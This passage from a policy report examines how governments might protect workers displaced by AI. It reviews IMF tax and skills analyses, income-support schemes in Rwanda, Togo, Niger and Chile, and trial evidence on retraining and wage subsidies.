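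This advice fits rich countries best. Their average tax rate on capital has fallen since the 1980s, and by 2018 it was almost 10 percentage points below the rate on labour. In emerging and developing economies, both rates are much lower, but capital is already taxed at a higher rate than labour, partly because few people pay personal income tax.

Poorer countries could still tax capital more effectively. The fiscal paper recommends better exchange of information about offshore accounts, higher taxes on capital gains and an additional tax on unusually high profits. It also supports the global minimum tax on companies, which reduces the pressure on governments to compete by cutting rates. These measures do not guarantee a country a share of AI profits if its firms only buy AI from a foreign supplier.

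### How the Skill Imbalance Index works

In January 2026, Jaumotte and colleagues turned to training. Their Skill Imbalance Index compares a country's likely demand for new skills with its likely supply, which they estimate in four steps:

1. They identify skills that were rare in American job advertisements in 2010–11 but have since become more common, such as using generative AI or the data program Power BI.
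2. They calculate how often American employers ask for these skills in each occupation, and apply the results to another country's mix of occupations. This gives the country's potential demand.
3. They calculate how many American graduates in each field of study have the skills, and apply those shares to the other country's graduates. This gives its potential supply, relative to the population aged 20 to 24.
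4. They divide both figures by the American ones and subtract supply from demand.

The index is

I = (D / D_US − S / S_US) / M

where D is demand, S is supply and M is the largest gap, positive or negative, for any country in the sample. Suppose a country has 60 per cent of the American level of demand and 30 per cent of the American level of supply. If the largest gap is 1.2, its index is (0.6 − 0.3) / 1.2, or 0.25. A positive score means that demand is high relative to supply, so the government should train people. A negative score means that it should help firms make use of the skills that graduates already have, for instance through easier credit and support for innovation.

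Jaumotte and colleagues recommend training for countries such as Brazil, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden, and helping firms absorb skills in countries such as Australia, Ireland and Poland. Brazil is the only middle-income country among these examples, and the rest have high incomes. They advise other emerging markets and low-income countries to provide training, help firms absorb skills and invest more in basic education.

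A larger version of the index covers 54 countries. It excludes low-income countries because graduates there are less likely to have the same skills as American graduates. Argentina, Sri Lanka and Vietnam have positive scores, which point to training, while Albania, Ecuador, Thailand and Türkiye have negative ones. Jaumotte and colleagues do not give these countries individual advice.

The same problem affects middle-income countries to some extent, since people with the same job title often do different work in richer and poorer countries. A score near zero can also mislead. India ranks close to the United States largely because its demand and supply are both low. The index does not measure job losses, so a government cannot use it to judge whether a dismissed clerk would find work after a training course.

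### What the IMF finds about young workers

Jaumotte and colleagues find that young workers, especially graduates, are more likely than older ones to be in jobs with high exposure to AI and low complementarity with it. Many of these are entry-level jobs. According to Digital Watch's *IMF chief sounds alarm at Davos 2026 over AI* (2026), Managing Director Kristalina Georgieva compared the effect on young people to a tsunami and warned of lasting harm to their careers.

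Most evidence of actual job losses comes from the United States. Jaumotte and colleagues compared local labour markets before and after employers began asking for AI skills. After five years, employment among workers of all ages in highly exposed occupations with low complementarity was 3.6 per cent lower in areas with greater demand for those skills than in other areas. Jaumotte and colleagues also cite research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found a 13 per cent relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated the gap at 19 per cent in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…*.

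Losses could take longer to appear in middle-income countries. Employers in Brazil and South Africa sought new AI skills in fewer than 2 per cent of job advertisements in 2024, after an adjustment for the kinds of jobs advertised online. But the new skills that did spread to these countries typically appeared only eight or nine months later than in the United States, so governments may not have long to prepare.

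The IMF economists recommend apprenticeships, internships, career guidance and more help in moving from school to work. They also want stronger unemployment insurance, although a graduate who has never had a job would not normally qualify for it. In their American data, new skills produced smaller employment gains where unemployment benefits were more generous, so they suggest linking benefits to retraining. The 2024 finding about robots concerned wages and the loss of existing work, so the two results do not conflict.

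### The shrinking tax base in the 2026 scenarios

In April 2026, the IMF published *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), a broader analysis of AI, labour markets and public policy. It reports on a workshop that the IMF held with University of Virginia economists in December 2025. Participants assumed that AI would be able to do a wide range of mental and manual work by the early 2030s, and discussed what would happen if employers adopted it gradually or very quickly.

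In both scenarios, public finances come under pressure because revenue falls while spending rises, as Houngbo also describes. For example, when a clerk loses her job, her employer stops paying $60 a month into social insurance for her, and she begins to draw a benefit of $180 a month. The insurance fund is $240 a month worse off, the amount it collects for four other clerks. Participants expected this pressure to be most severe in countries that use AI services but do not produce them.

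The workshop produced more radical advice than the 2024 paper. Barhoumi and colleagues recommend separating safety nets from employment status, which brings the IMF closer to the World Bank's position. If AI is adopted rapidly, governments might also have to consider a universal basic income. Some participants doubted that retraining would help much if the occupations people train for were shrinking too.

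The note reports opinions from a workshop, so it is weaker evidence of IMF policy than an Executive Board decision. Barhoumi and colleagues list a fuller paper on labour market policy, *From Insurance to Reallocation*, as forthcoming. They already favour helping people move into new work over slowing the adoption of AI.

### Country reviews, loans and social spending floors

The IMF's web page *Artificial Intelligence* says that staff are bringing AI into country reviews and technical assistance. It mentions no loan programme that protects workers displaced by AI. The IMF's *Switzerland* (2026), a background paper for a country review, covers AI and labour demand, but Switzerland is a rich country that already has unemployment insurance.

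Many IMF loans to poorer countries include a floor, or minimum, for social spending, which is the closest these loans come to protecting workers displaced by AI. The IMF adopted these floors long before generative AI, to protect spending on health, education or cash transfers while governments cut their deficits. A floor is usually an indicative target, so a government that misses it can still receive the next instalment of its loan, whereas a government that breaks a binding limit on its deficit normally needs a waiver from the IMF's Executive Board.

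*The IMF and Social Protection* (2017), a report by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, found that many spending floors covered broad categories, so a government could meet its target without protecting the most vulnerable people. For instance, a floor that counts all education spending does not guarantee any support for a clerk who loses their job.

Critics argue that the floors are too weak to offset the rest of a programme. In *Bandage on a Bullet Wound* (2023), Human Rights Watch reviewed 38 loan programmes from the first three years of the pandemic and concluded that the floors did not adequately protect people from spending cuts and higher consumption taxes. Oxfam calculated the same year that the IMF told a group of poor countries to cut four dollars for every dollar it encouraged them to spend on public goods. Ortiz and Shoulder expect AI to lead to similar cuts as revenue falls,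 although their article does not discuss IMF loans.

The IMF replies that governments usually ask for a loan when they are already short of money. It argues that without the loan they might have to make deeper cuts more quickly, and that high inflation could hurt poor households more than a programme does. In a strategy adopted in 2019, the IMF also told staff to consider whether social spending is adequate as well as affordable. Oxfam's ratio cannot be used to test the IMF's defence, because it compares measures within programmes and does not show what governments would have spent without them. But a government's need to cut its deficit does not explain why the deficit limit should be binding and the social spending floor should not.

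AI could make this difference in status more important. Suppose a country with a GDP of $50 billion has agreed to limit its deficit to 3 per cent of GDP, or $1.5 billion, and expects to reach that limit. AI then reduces the revenue it collects from wages by $50 million, and the government wants to spend $100 million on displaced workers. To stay within the limit, it would have to find $150 million through cuts to other spending or higher taxes, even if it had already met its social spending floor.

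IMF programmes often contain adjustors, clauses that change a target automatically when, for example, foreign aid arrives late. A similar clause could raise the deficit limit when job losses trigger payments to displaced workers. The government would still need to borrow the money, and the IMF would have to be confident that the country could repay it.

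## Income protection schemes in Rwanda, Togo, Niger and Chile

The World Bank cites examples from several countries to support its plan for portable benefits and automatic triggers. Of its main examples, only Chile's unemployment insurance pays people because they have lost a job. Rwanda's EjoHeza is a pension scheme, Togo's Novissi was an emergency payment during the pandemic, and Niger's adaptive transfers respond to drought. None of the four governments designed its scheme for job losses caused by AI, so it is useful to ask how much each scheme would pay a clerk whose employer replaced her with software, and how soon.

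### Rwanda's EjoHeza savings accounts

Rwanda created the EjoHeza pension scheme by law in 2017 for people outside the compulsory pension system. Only about 8 per cent of Rwanda's 5.4 million workers belonged to a pension scheme, according to The New Times' *Inside five year strategy to double savings rate*. The Rwanda Social Security Board, which runs EjoHeza, describes it as a defined-contribution scheme, in which a member's pension depends on how much she pays in and what the money earns.

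Members use their national digital identity and a mobile phone. There is no minimum contribution, which suits people with irregular earnings. The World Bank reports that the government pays the running costs, so the whole contribution goes into savings. The government also adds incentives for eligible savers.

Enrolment has grown quickly. The New Times' *EjoHeza saving scheme* reports that EjoHeza had about 4.7 million registered members and 4 million active savers by December 2025. The Social Security Board attributes the gap mainly to new members who had not yet contributed. This suggests that "active" may include people who contribute only occasionally.

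Ejo Heza balances are tiny, averaging about 22,000 Rwandan francs (roughly $15) per active saver, based on total assets of 87 billion francs. Three years earlier the average was about $17.50, judging by the asset and membership figures in the World Bank's *The Promise of Ejo Heza*. Rwandans paid in 14.55 billion francs in the 2025/26 fiscal year, according to Umunota's *Rwandans save over RWF 14 billion in Ejo Heza scheme in 2025/26*. This beat the national target, but it is only about 300 francs a month for each of the 4 million savers. An office worker on a steady salary would probably save more.

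A saver in Rwanda's informal sector pension scheme would also have trouble withdrawing her money early. *Rwf 23.2 billion saved into informal sector pension scheme* (2022) gives the original rules, under which members could withdraw up to 40 per cent of their savings early, but only if they had more than 4 million francs and only for education or housing. The average active saver has about 20,000 francs.

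In January 2026, Rwanda's cabinet approved changes to the EjoHeza savings scheme that would let members withdraw up to 30 per cent of their savings before retirement and keep the rest invested. For the average saver, 30 per cent is about 6,500 francs, or less than $5. A clerk who saved 5 per cent of her wage every month would need five and a half years before she could withdraw one month's pay. With interest at 12 per cent a year, roughly what EjoHeza has earned, she would still need more than four years.

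EjoHeza can't replace a lost wage, and a larger early withdrawal would leave the saver with a smaller pension. But World Bank figures show that informal workers made up 87 per cent of savers, so the accounts give Rwanda a way to identify millions of people who appear on no payroll. If the government introduced a grant for people who lose their work, it could use these records to help deliver it, though it would still have to decide who qualified and find the money.

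### Togo's Novissi payments

Togo's government launched Novissi, a cash transfer scheme, on 8 April 2020, soon after lockdowns had forced many people to stop working. The government had no register of poor households, so it used the electoral roll, which it had updated a few months earlier. The roll recorded each voter's occupation and home area, and people in and around Lomé, the capital, qualified if their listed occupation was informal. They applied by dialling a code on a basic mobile phone and received payments through mobile money, without meeting an official.

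Women received about $22.50 a month and men about $20, in two instalments, for three months. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) reports that roughly 510,000 people received money in this phase. The World Bank attributes Novissi's speed to Togo's existing mobile money system.

The Lomé payments had ended by the time the government and the charity GiveDirectly extended Novissi to poor rural areas later that year. They had enough money for 29 per cent of people in the places they chose, so they needed a way to find the poorest. Aiken and colleagues helped them do this in two steps:

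1. They used estimates of wealth derived from satellite images to identify the poorest 100 of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas.
2. They surveyed thousands of mobile phone users about their living conditions and matched the answers to records of how each person used the phone. Machine-learning software found patterns in these records that went with poverty, and then estimated how poor other subscribers were.

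The method missed 53 per cent of the poorest 29 per cent of phone users in those cantons. Of the alternatives available at the time, choosing whole prefectures or cantons would have missed 61 to 67 per cent, and the Lomé rule on informal occupations would have missed 78 per cent. Many of the people the software selected by mistake were probably poor too, since more than half of Togo's population lives below the poverty line.

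These error rates are less certain than they look, because the phone survey did not measure household consumption. The researchers instead estimated poverty from other answers, and this estimate captures only about 48 per cent of the variation in consumption. A good household register might have worked better than phone records. In a simulation of a national programme, the phone method missed half of the poorest people, while a perfectly calibrated scoring system based on household surveys missed 37 per cent. Real scoring systems, however, become less accurate as their data age.

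Low registration, as well as software errors, limited who received the rural payments. About 40 per cent of eligible people tried to register, and 72 per cent of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. If these obstacles and the software's errors were independent, only about 14 in every 100 of the poorest people would have received payments. Aiken and colleagues warn that the obstacles overlap, so this estimate is rough. In rural areas, 33 per cent of women owned a phone, compared with 71 per cent of men.

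Aiken and colleagues studied whom Novissi selected but did not measure how the payments affected recipients. Their results support using phone data to find poor people quickly in an emergency, but do not show whether the payments were large enough.

Neither version of Novissi would identify a displaced clerk by her loss of income. The electoral roll would list her old office job, so the Lomé rule would exclude her even if she now sold food. The rural method would estimate her wealth from months of phone use, mostly from when she still had a salary. Aiken and colleagues suggest that software might instead be trained to recognise people whose consumption has recently fallen, but they did not test this.

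The amount would also be a problem. For a clerk who had earned $400 a month, $22.50 would replace less than 6 per cent of her wage, and the payments would stop after three months. She would have no right to them unless the government opened a new round.

### Niger's drought transfers

Niger has gone further than Togo in deciding beforehand when to pay. It developed its drought response with help from the Sahel Adaptive Social Protection Program, a fund that the World Bank manages for six countries with support from four European donors. The trigger for payments is an index that uses rainfall and evaporation data to estimate whether crops have had enough water. The index closely tracks the millet harvest, and officials calculate it at the end of the growing season in October.

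According to the World Bank's *Responding faster to droughts with satellites and adaptive social protection in Niger*, emergency transfers go to 22 per cent of a commune's population if the index falls 10 per cent below the commune's long-term median, and to 44 per cent if it falls 25 per cent below. Each recipient household gets 15,000 CFA francs a month, about $24, for a year.

The pilot's first use, in 2021, was only partly automatic. Two pilot communes crossed the threshold, and the government chose to add the two communes with the lowest index values in the country. Together they had about 15,400 recipient households. Niger also kept a second trigger, a regional food security assessment, in case the satellite index missed an emergency.

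Payments began in March 2022, about four months after the trigger. The World Bank's *Tackling food insecurity with satellites and cash* attributes part of the delay to officials selecting and enrolling households only after the drought had started, and to contracts with payment firms, which took almost two months. The money still arrived about three months before the usual aid. But a dismissed clerk with a few weeks' savings could not wait four months, so a government that wanted a trigger for job losses would have to enrol workers and sign payment contracts beforehand.

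### What the Niger trial measured

Niger's programme also produced a randomised trial, which is the strongest evidence on the timing of payments in any of these schemes. *What is the value of early response?* (2022) sets out the trial's registered plan to divide 160 to 180 villages at random into three groups. All would receive the same total, worth roughly 10 to 15 per cent of a household's annual consumption. One group would get a few large payments before the lean season, when food runs short. Another would get large payments during it, as in a traditional aid programme, and the third smaller payments throughout.

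In *The Earlier the Better?*, Pople, Premand and colleagues (2025) found that large early payments improved economic welfare and psychological well-being before and during the lean season more than the traditional response did. They also tended to do better than payments spread over the year. The differences disappeared after the lean season, and the timing had no discernible effect on how people made a living.

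Because every group received cash, the trial shows only the benefit of paying it early. It also does not fully support the World Bank's claim in Spotlight 5 that timely support under Niger's programme improved consumption, income and well-being. For that claim, the Bank cites a different experiment, by Bossuroy and colleagues, which had no drought trigger. That experiment added business training, coaching, savings groups and a grant of 80,000 CFA francs to Niger's regular cash transfers, according to the World Bank's *Mapping Impact in Niger*.

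The results suggest that early payments could also help workers displaced by AI. But Niger's farmers expected another harvest within a year. A clerk displaced by AI may never get her old job back, so she would need a new source of income even if the payment came early.

### Why drought is easier to define

A trigger is also easier to design for drought than for job losses from AI, because officials know when to expect the harvest. They can check the drought index against many years of weather records and crop yields. They know roughly when food will run short and when the next harvest should end the emergency. They could not predict the timing of a fall in call-centre employment in the same way, and a few years of data from before AI could do the work would be a poor guide to how far employment might fall.

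Niger uses the index to select a commune, and officials then choose households by how poor and vulnerable they are. They don't have to establish which farmers lost income because of the drought. In a city where one call centre had closed, the same method might miss the former agents altogether.

A drought index can still miss much of what causes hunger. Vogel, Jack and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Change, Conflict, Food Security and Social Protection in Niger*, show that poor rain, locusts, poverty and high millet prices all contributed to Niger's 2005 food crisis. They also identify conflict as a major cause of food insecurity in many places.

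Niger has tested its trigger for drought payments only on a small scale. The drought response reached about 5,000 households in its second year, while emergency payments during the pandemic reached roughly 380,000. The World Bank's *Sahel Adaptive Social Protection Program* reports that the project behind the pilot closed in June 2025 and that the government continues to receive technical help with triggers and digital payments.

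### Chile's accounts and shared fund

Chile's unemployment insurance fits the clerk's situation much better, although Chile is now a high-income country. Membership is compulsory for private-sector employees whose contracts began after early October 2002. Contributions equal 3 per cent of the wage, up to a ceiling. The scheme divides them between a personal account and a shared solidarity fund (Vidal, 2020, *Seguro de Cesantía*).

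| Contract | Worker pays | Employer pays | Goes to the worker's account | Goes to the shared fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 0.6% | 2.4% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Fixed-term | nothing | 3.0% | 2.8% | 0.2% |

The government adds a fixed annual sum to the shared fund. When a member loses her job, she first uses the money in her own account. If it runs out before she has received all the payments set by law, the shared fund pays the rest.

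To use the fund, she needs ten monthly contributions in the two years before her dismissal, the last three in a row with the same employer. ChileAtiende's *Fondo de Cesantía Solidario (FCS)*, a page on the government's public services website, lists the accepted reasons for losing a job. They include the company's needs, bankruptcy and the end of a fixed-term contract. She could therefore still use the fund if her employer let such a contract expire because AI could do the work. But resignation is not on the list, so if the firm persuaded her to resign, she could draw only on her own savings.

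Chile eased access to the scheme and raised its benefits in October 2023 through *Ley Núm. 21.628* (Diario Oficial, 2023). For example, the second month's payment rose from 55 to 60 per cent of the former wage, as the labour ministry announced in *Mejora los beneficios y flexibiliza el acceso a este instrumento*.

### One dismissed clerk's benefit, month by month

Suppose a clerk in Santiago has a permanent contract and earns 800,000 pesos a month. After 18 months, her employer gives her work to an AI system and dismisses her on the ground of the company's needs. By then, her account has received 2.2 per cent of her wage each month, or 17,600 pesos, for a total of 316,800 pesos. The table uses rates from Chile's official gazette (Diario Oficial, *Actualiza tablas de valores superiores e inferiores*, 2026) that apply until the end of February 2027. It excludes investment returns, fees and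 any severance pay.

| Month without work | Share of former wage | Payment (pesos) | From her account | From the shared fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 560,000 | 316,800 | 243,200 |
| Second | 60% | 480,000 | 0 | 480,000 |
| Third | 45% | 360,000 | 0 | 360,000 |
| Fourth | 40% | 320,000 | 0 | 320,000 |
| Fifth | 35% | 280,000 | 0 | 280,000 |
| Total | | 2,000,000 | 316,800 | 1,683,200 |

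She receives two and a half months' wages over five months, and the shared fund pays 84 per cent of the total. Her savings alone would have run out during the first month. If she had worked for about nine and a half years before her dismissal, her own account could have covered all five payments.

A worker on the $400 wage used in earlier examples would receive a total of $1,000 under Chile's percentages, compared with $540 under the ordinary minimum in the ILO's Convention No. 102 and $1,200 under Convention No. 168. The Chilean benefit starts higher than either but falls every month, which encourages people to find work quickly but could be hard on a clerk who needs six months to retrain.

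If she had been on a fixed-term contract, she would have received 1.56 million pesos, because the rates start at 60 per cent and drop to 40 per cent in the second month. Well-paid workers also get a smaller share of their wages from the fund. The fund's first payment to someone on a permanent contract can't exceed 1,004,003 pesos, so a designer who earned 2 million would get about half her wage instead of 70 per cent. In Vidal's worked example, withdrawals from a member's own account have no such ceiling.

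Recipients must register with the national job exchange. They lose the fund's payments if they refuse a suitable job or training course without good reason. They may turn down work that pays less than half their last wage or is unrelated to their previous skills. These exceptions mean the clerk does not have to take just any job, but they may also delay her move out of a shrinking occupation.

Chile's solidarity unemployment fund pays pension contributions for unemployed workers while they look for a job. Since the country's pension reform, it does so even for people still drawing on their individual unemployment accounts, according to ChileAtiende's *Seguro de Lagunas Previsionales*. A clerk displaced by AI would therefore lose less of her future pension than one in a country where contributions stop when the job ends.

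### An automatic extension that AI might not trigger

Chile already has an automatic trigger for extra unemployment payments. People who are still out of work after five months can receive two more payments if the national unemployment rate is more than 1 percentage point above its average over the previous four years. The Santiago clerk would get 240,000 pesos each time, which is 30 per cent of her former wage.

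This rule suits a sudden recession better than gradual displacement. If AI replaced 20,000 office workers in a labour force of 10 million, the unemployment rate would rise by at most 0.2 points. A slow rise in unemployment would also pull up the four-year average. If the rate climbed steadily by 0.4 points a year, it would stay only about 0.8 points above the average and never trigger the extra payments, which would require a rise of more than half a point a year.

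### Who remains outside, and the strain on the fund

Chile's scheme excludes the self-employed, public employees, members of the armed forces and trainees. It has covered domestic workers since October 2020. According to ChileAtiende, people who do not meet the scheme's conditions can apply for a separate unemployment subsidy. Graduates who are never hired by a firm get nothing from the insurance.

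If the clerk starts selling food after her dismissal, she can in practice keep collecting her benefit, because the payments stop when a new job or contribution appears on her record. This could support her through her first months of informal work, but it could also discourage her from taking a formal job, which would end the payments at once.

Villalobos Andueza (2026) calculates in *Sala Cuna Universal y sostenibilidad del Seguro de Cesantía* that about 12 million people belonged to Chile's unemployment insurance scheme in March 2026, but only around 44 per cent of them were contributing. The number of people claiming benefits each month rose from an average of 3.9 per cent of the number of contributors in 2010–19 to 4.6 per cent in 2022–26.

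In Chile, claims by people in their twenties have increased since early 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, but this is not evidence of displacement by AI. As a share of contributors, claims rose by 0.7 percentage points both in this group and among people aged 30 to 45, and unemployment had been climbing since about 2013.

The insurance still takes in more than it pays out, but its margin has shrunk. Contributions and state payments were 2.2 times its spending in 2010–19 and 1.5 times in 2022–26. A childcare bill under discussion in July 2026 would redirect 0.35 percentage points of employers' contributions to a new fund for nurseries. If benefits stayed the same, this would reduce the ratio from 1.5 to about 1.3. Villalobos Andueza considers the plan compatible with the scheme's current finances but recommends regular checks. Large-scale displacement would reduce the margin further.

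A poorer country that copied Chile's design could cover only the minority of workers whose employers register them and pay contributions every month. They would include many of the office workers AI is most likely to replace, so the insurance could still be worth setting up.

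## Retraining programmes and their measured effects

Chile expects people who draw on its shared unemployment fund to accept suitable training, and the ILO, the World Bank and the IMF also want governments to retrain displaced workers. Retraining can restore a displaced clerk's income if she can learn a skill that employers want, afford to live while she learns it and find a job afterwards. The skill must also keep its value long enough to repay the cost of the course, which it won't if AI takes over that work too.

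Governments could end up using some ordinary courses to train people for jobs that are about to disappear. *Job Training and Job Search Assistance Policies in Developing Countries* (Carranza and McKenzie, 2023) reports that most courses teach trades such as hairdressing, carpentry or plumbing, but others teach data entry and office software. Data entry is among the work that AI can most easily do. Most of the available evidence on training comes from before generative AI, when trainees faced less risk of this kind.

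### What training adds to employment and earnings

Counting the trainees who find jobs overstates a course's effect, because some would have found work without it. The most reliable studies are randomised trials, in which applicants are given places at random and researchers later compare those who got a place with those who did not.

Agarwal and Mani (2025) pooled the results of such trials in *New evidence on vocational and apprenticeship training programs in developing countries* and found that access to training raised employment by 5 per cent and earnings by 11 per cent. An earlier version of their analysis, which Carranza and McKenzie cite, found gains of 4 percentage points in employment and 8.2 per cent in earnings. That employment gain means four more people in work for every 100 offered training, with a margin of error from two to six.

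Large government programmes tend to do worse. Carranza and McKenzie found five randomised trials of programmes that trained at least 5,000 people a year, in Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, the Dominican Republic, Ghana and Türkiye. Except among Colombian women, employment rose by 2 percentage points or less. Quality is hard to maintain across hundreds of training centres, and people who have all learned the same skill compete for the same jobs. The Colombian programme had the most lasting results. Up to a decade later, its trainees were still 3.8 percentage points more likely to have a formal job.

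People who run or attend retraining courses expect them to help far more than they do. In the Turkish trial, applicants thought the training would raise their chances of employment by 32 percentage points, and staff at the public employment office expected 24. The measured effect after a year was 2 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Courses run by private providers did better at first, but their advantage disappeared within three years.

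Researchers disagree about whether training should include time in a workplace. J-PAL, a network of economists who run randomised trials, counted positive results in seven of twelve programmes with an internship or other on-the-job component. But Agarwal and Mani found that all the gains came from classroom courses, and that apprenticeships had no clear effect, alone or combined with classroom teaching. Their analysis is a better guide to the average effect, because J-PAL's count doesn't account for the size and precision of each result. Some apprenticeships may still work well, as programmes differ widely.

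### The cost of each additional job

The cost per trainee and the effect on employment together give the cost of getting one more person into work:

cost per additional person employed = cost per trainee / increase in the probability of employment

In Uganda, the non-governmental organisation BRAC ran a six-month vocational course that did unusually well. It taught only trades with substantial demand for skilled workers, through a few providers chosen for their quality. In a trial by Alfonsi and colleagues, 697 young people received this training. Averaged over three years, those assigned to it were 9 percentage points more likely to be employed than the control group. The training cost $470 per trainee, or about $5,200 for each additional person in work ($470 / 0.09).

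The table compares this course with a subsidised apprenticeship programme in Côte d'Ivoire that Crépon and Premand studied. The costs and effects come from Carranza and McKenzie.

| | Uganda, vocational course | Côte d'Ivoire, apprenticeships |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | $470 | $2,045 |
| Increase in employment | 9 points | 2 points or less |
| Cost per additional person employed | about $5,200 | at least $100,000 |
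| Increase in monthly earnings | $6.10 (25%) | $16.20 (16.9%) |
| Time for extra earnings to equal the cost | 6.4 years | 10.5 years |

The Ivorian cost per job is so high because the programme mainly raised earnings and had little effect on whether people had work, so this measure understates its benefits. The payback period is a fairer measure, although it leaves out any income that trainees gave up while learning. The percentage gains in earnings look large in both countries only because the trainees were earning very little.

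Across nine earlier trials, employment rose by an average of 2.3 percentage points, and each additional person employed cost between $17,000 and $60,000. Even the lower figure is about three and a half years' pay for a clerk who earned $400 a month.

IOB's *Systematic review youth unemployment*, a Dutch government summary of work by ILO and World Bank researchers, reports more favourable results. It covers more than 170 programmes, and nearly three quarters of the available cost–benefit analyses found that benefits exceeded costs. That share may be too high, since evaluators have more reason to publish such an analysis when a programme has worked. Many calculations also depend on how long the gains last. Carranza and McKenzie estimate that gains would often need to last five to ten years or more to cover a programme's costs, which is longer than most studies follow people.

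Five to ten years is also a long time for a digital skill to stay useful, given how quickly AI agents have improved on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. If AI made the Ugandan trainees' new skills worthless after three years, they would have gained about $220 each from a course that cost $470.

### Job matching and wage subsidies

Help with finding a job costs much less than training, often $25 or less per person. It includes job fairs, text messages about vacancies and practice interviews. By 2017, economists had tested ten such measures in randomised trials in developing countries, and nine had no significant effect on employment.

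A trial in Jordan shows why a low cost per participant can be misleading. Groh and colleagues tested young graduates' skills and made more than 1,000 matches between graduates and firms. The graduates turned down many interviews and rejected or quickly left most of the jobs they were offered. Only nine matches led to a job that lasted a month, and the cost per person placed was about $22,000.

Measures that help people prove their existing skills look more promising. In Ethiopia, a workshop that certified jobseekers' skills and prepared them for interviews made them 6.9 percentage points more likely to have permanent work. Such a workshop could suit a dismissed clerk, who may be good at dealing with customers or checking figures but have no certificate.

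Under a wage subsidy, the government pays part of a new recruit's wage for a limited period. Groh and colleagues gave female graduates of Jordanian community colleges six-month wage subsidy vouchers. Employment rose by 38 percentage points while the vouchers were valid, but the effect disappeared soon after they expired. In South Africa, employers had to register the worker formally to claim a similar subsidy, and firms used the vouchers to hire only 30 of the 1,500 young people who received them. Conditions that steer people into formal jobs, like those in China's hiring subsidy, may therefore also deter employers.

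Levy Yeyati et al. reach a more favourable conclusion. They find that wage subsidies and vocational training both have significant positive effects, and they stress individual follow-up and careful targeting.

Subsidies can also keep people in their existing jobs. During the global financial crisis, Mexico subsidised wages in some manufacturing industries, and employment there was 6 to 13 per cent higher than in industries that didn't qualify. The subsidised firms expected demand to recover, whereas a bank that has replaced its data-entry clerks with software has no reason to expect to need them again.

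### From young jobseekers to dismissed clerks

Most of these programmes served young people with little work experience. The IOB review, for instance, included only programmes aimed mainly at people aged about 15 to 35. A clerk in her forties with years of office experience may learn a related job faster than a school leaver. But part of that experience loses its value when her occupation shrinks, and she has fewer working years left to recover the cost of a course.

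In *The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining*, Busso, Cristia and colleagues (2022) reviewed 40 programmes for the Inter-American Development Bank. They tried to leave out courses for first-time jobseekers, so their findings apply more closely to displaced workers. On average, training raised the probability of having a job by 2.6 percentage points. Shorter courses, courses in technical skills and courses from private providers seemed to do better. In Latin America and the Caribbean, however, the effect on employment was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

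Even this only loosely approximates workers displaced by AI. Only four of the 40 programmes specifically served older workers, and some were in rich countries such as Denmark. The sample also includes the Dominican Republic's Juventud y Empleo ("Youth and Employment"). An average gain of two or three points is probably a reasonable starting assumption for office workers, but the actual gain could be larger or smaller.

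Training can raise displaced workers' earnings but leave them worse paid than before they lost their jobs. Suppose a clerk who used to earn $400 a month can now find only a job that pays $250. If training raised that wage by 11 per cent, she would earn about $278, which is $122 less than before. The training would still look successful in a trial that compared her with a displaced colleague who had no training.

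She would also need money to live on during the course. If she could earn $200 a month selling food, six months of full-time study would cost her $1,200 in lost income, more than twice what BRAC's course costs to provide. Without an unemployment benefit, she might have to turn down even a free place.

### SENAI, Skill India and South Africa's training levy

The World Development Report presents three national systems as models. One is Brazil's National Service for Industrial Training (SENAI), which industrial employers fund through a payroll levy. It designs courses with industry and enrols 2.2 million students a year. According to the World Bank, SENAI and Skill India, the Indian government's training campaign, both link public money to skills that industry needs and have achieved higher employment rates.

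The evidence cited for SENAI is one 2016 study by the economists Carlos Villalobos Barría and Stephan Klasen. Its results may not carry over to office workers who need a new occupation, because it was published long before employers could use generative AI and SENAI mainly prepares people for industrial work.

The World Bank's account of Skill India relies on the country's own skills ministry, but the state auditor's findings are far less favourable. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Skill Development under Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana* (2025) examines the campaign's flagship scheme from 2015 to 2022. The government released about 102 billion rupees for the scheme, and 11 million people received certificates. Nearly half of these certificates recognised skills people already had and involved no new training.

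Of the 5.6 million people who completed training and received a certificate, 41 per cent found work, according to the scheme's records. The placement rate was 17 per cent in the first phase, 51 per cent in the second and 13 per cent in the third. The ministry blamed the pandemic for low placement, but this can't explain the poor results of the first phase, which began in 2015. In 2022 the ministry had said the main reason was that officials chose which jobs to train people for without analysing skill gaps or market demand.

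The records are also unreliable. In Kerala, auditors asked three companies about 49 trainees whom training providers claimed to have placed with them. The companies had hired only five, and had not issued the job letters and wage slips for the others. The state later recovered money from the providers and blacklisted them. About a tenth of all recorded placements were for self-employed tailors, and the scheme accepted a letter from the trainee as proof of self-employment.

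Even an accurate placement rate would not show how many people found work because of the scheme. If the scheme raised employment by 2 percentage points, as in the Turkish trial, it put about 112,000 additional people into work, compared with 2.3 million recorded placements. The scheme's fourth phase no longer treats placement as its final outcome. It has added on-the-job training, and the ministry says it will track people for a year after they receive a certificate. Tracking could produce better data, particularly if the ministry also followed similar people who did not get a place on the scheme.

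A 1 per cent levy on employers' payrolls funds South Africa's sector education and training authorities. Employers, unions and the government jointly run them and set training priorities for each industry. The authorities resemble the sectoral skills councils that the ILO recommends. The World Bank praises how they are organised, not how many trainees find jobs, and notes that the system is undergoing reform.

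A training levy makes every firm above the threshold contribute, including those that would rather hire workers trained by competitors. But because the levy is based on wages, revenue falls when firms cut their payrolls. If a company with 100 clerks on $400 a month replaced 40 of them with AI, its monthly payment under a 1% levy would fall from $400 to $240, just as more people needed training.

### Certificates in AI skills

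Governments, technology companies and charities now offer courses in AI itself. The World Bank's examples mostly measure how many people take part:

| Programme | Reported result | Why it doesn't show jobs gained |
|---|---|---|
| AI bootcamps for vocational students in Kenya | More than 78,000 have achieved "AI fluency" | Counts people who reached a standard, not people hired |
| Microsoft's Mesh platform in Kenya | Reaches over 1 million very small businesses a month | Counts users, who already have work |
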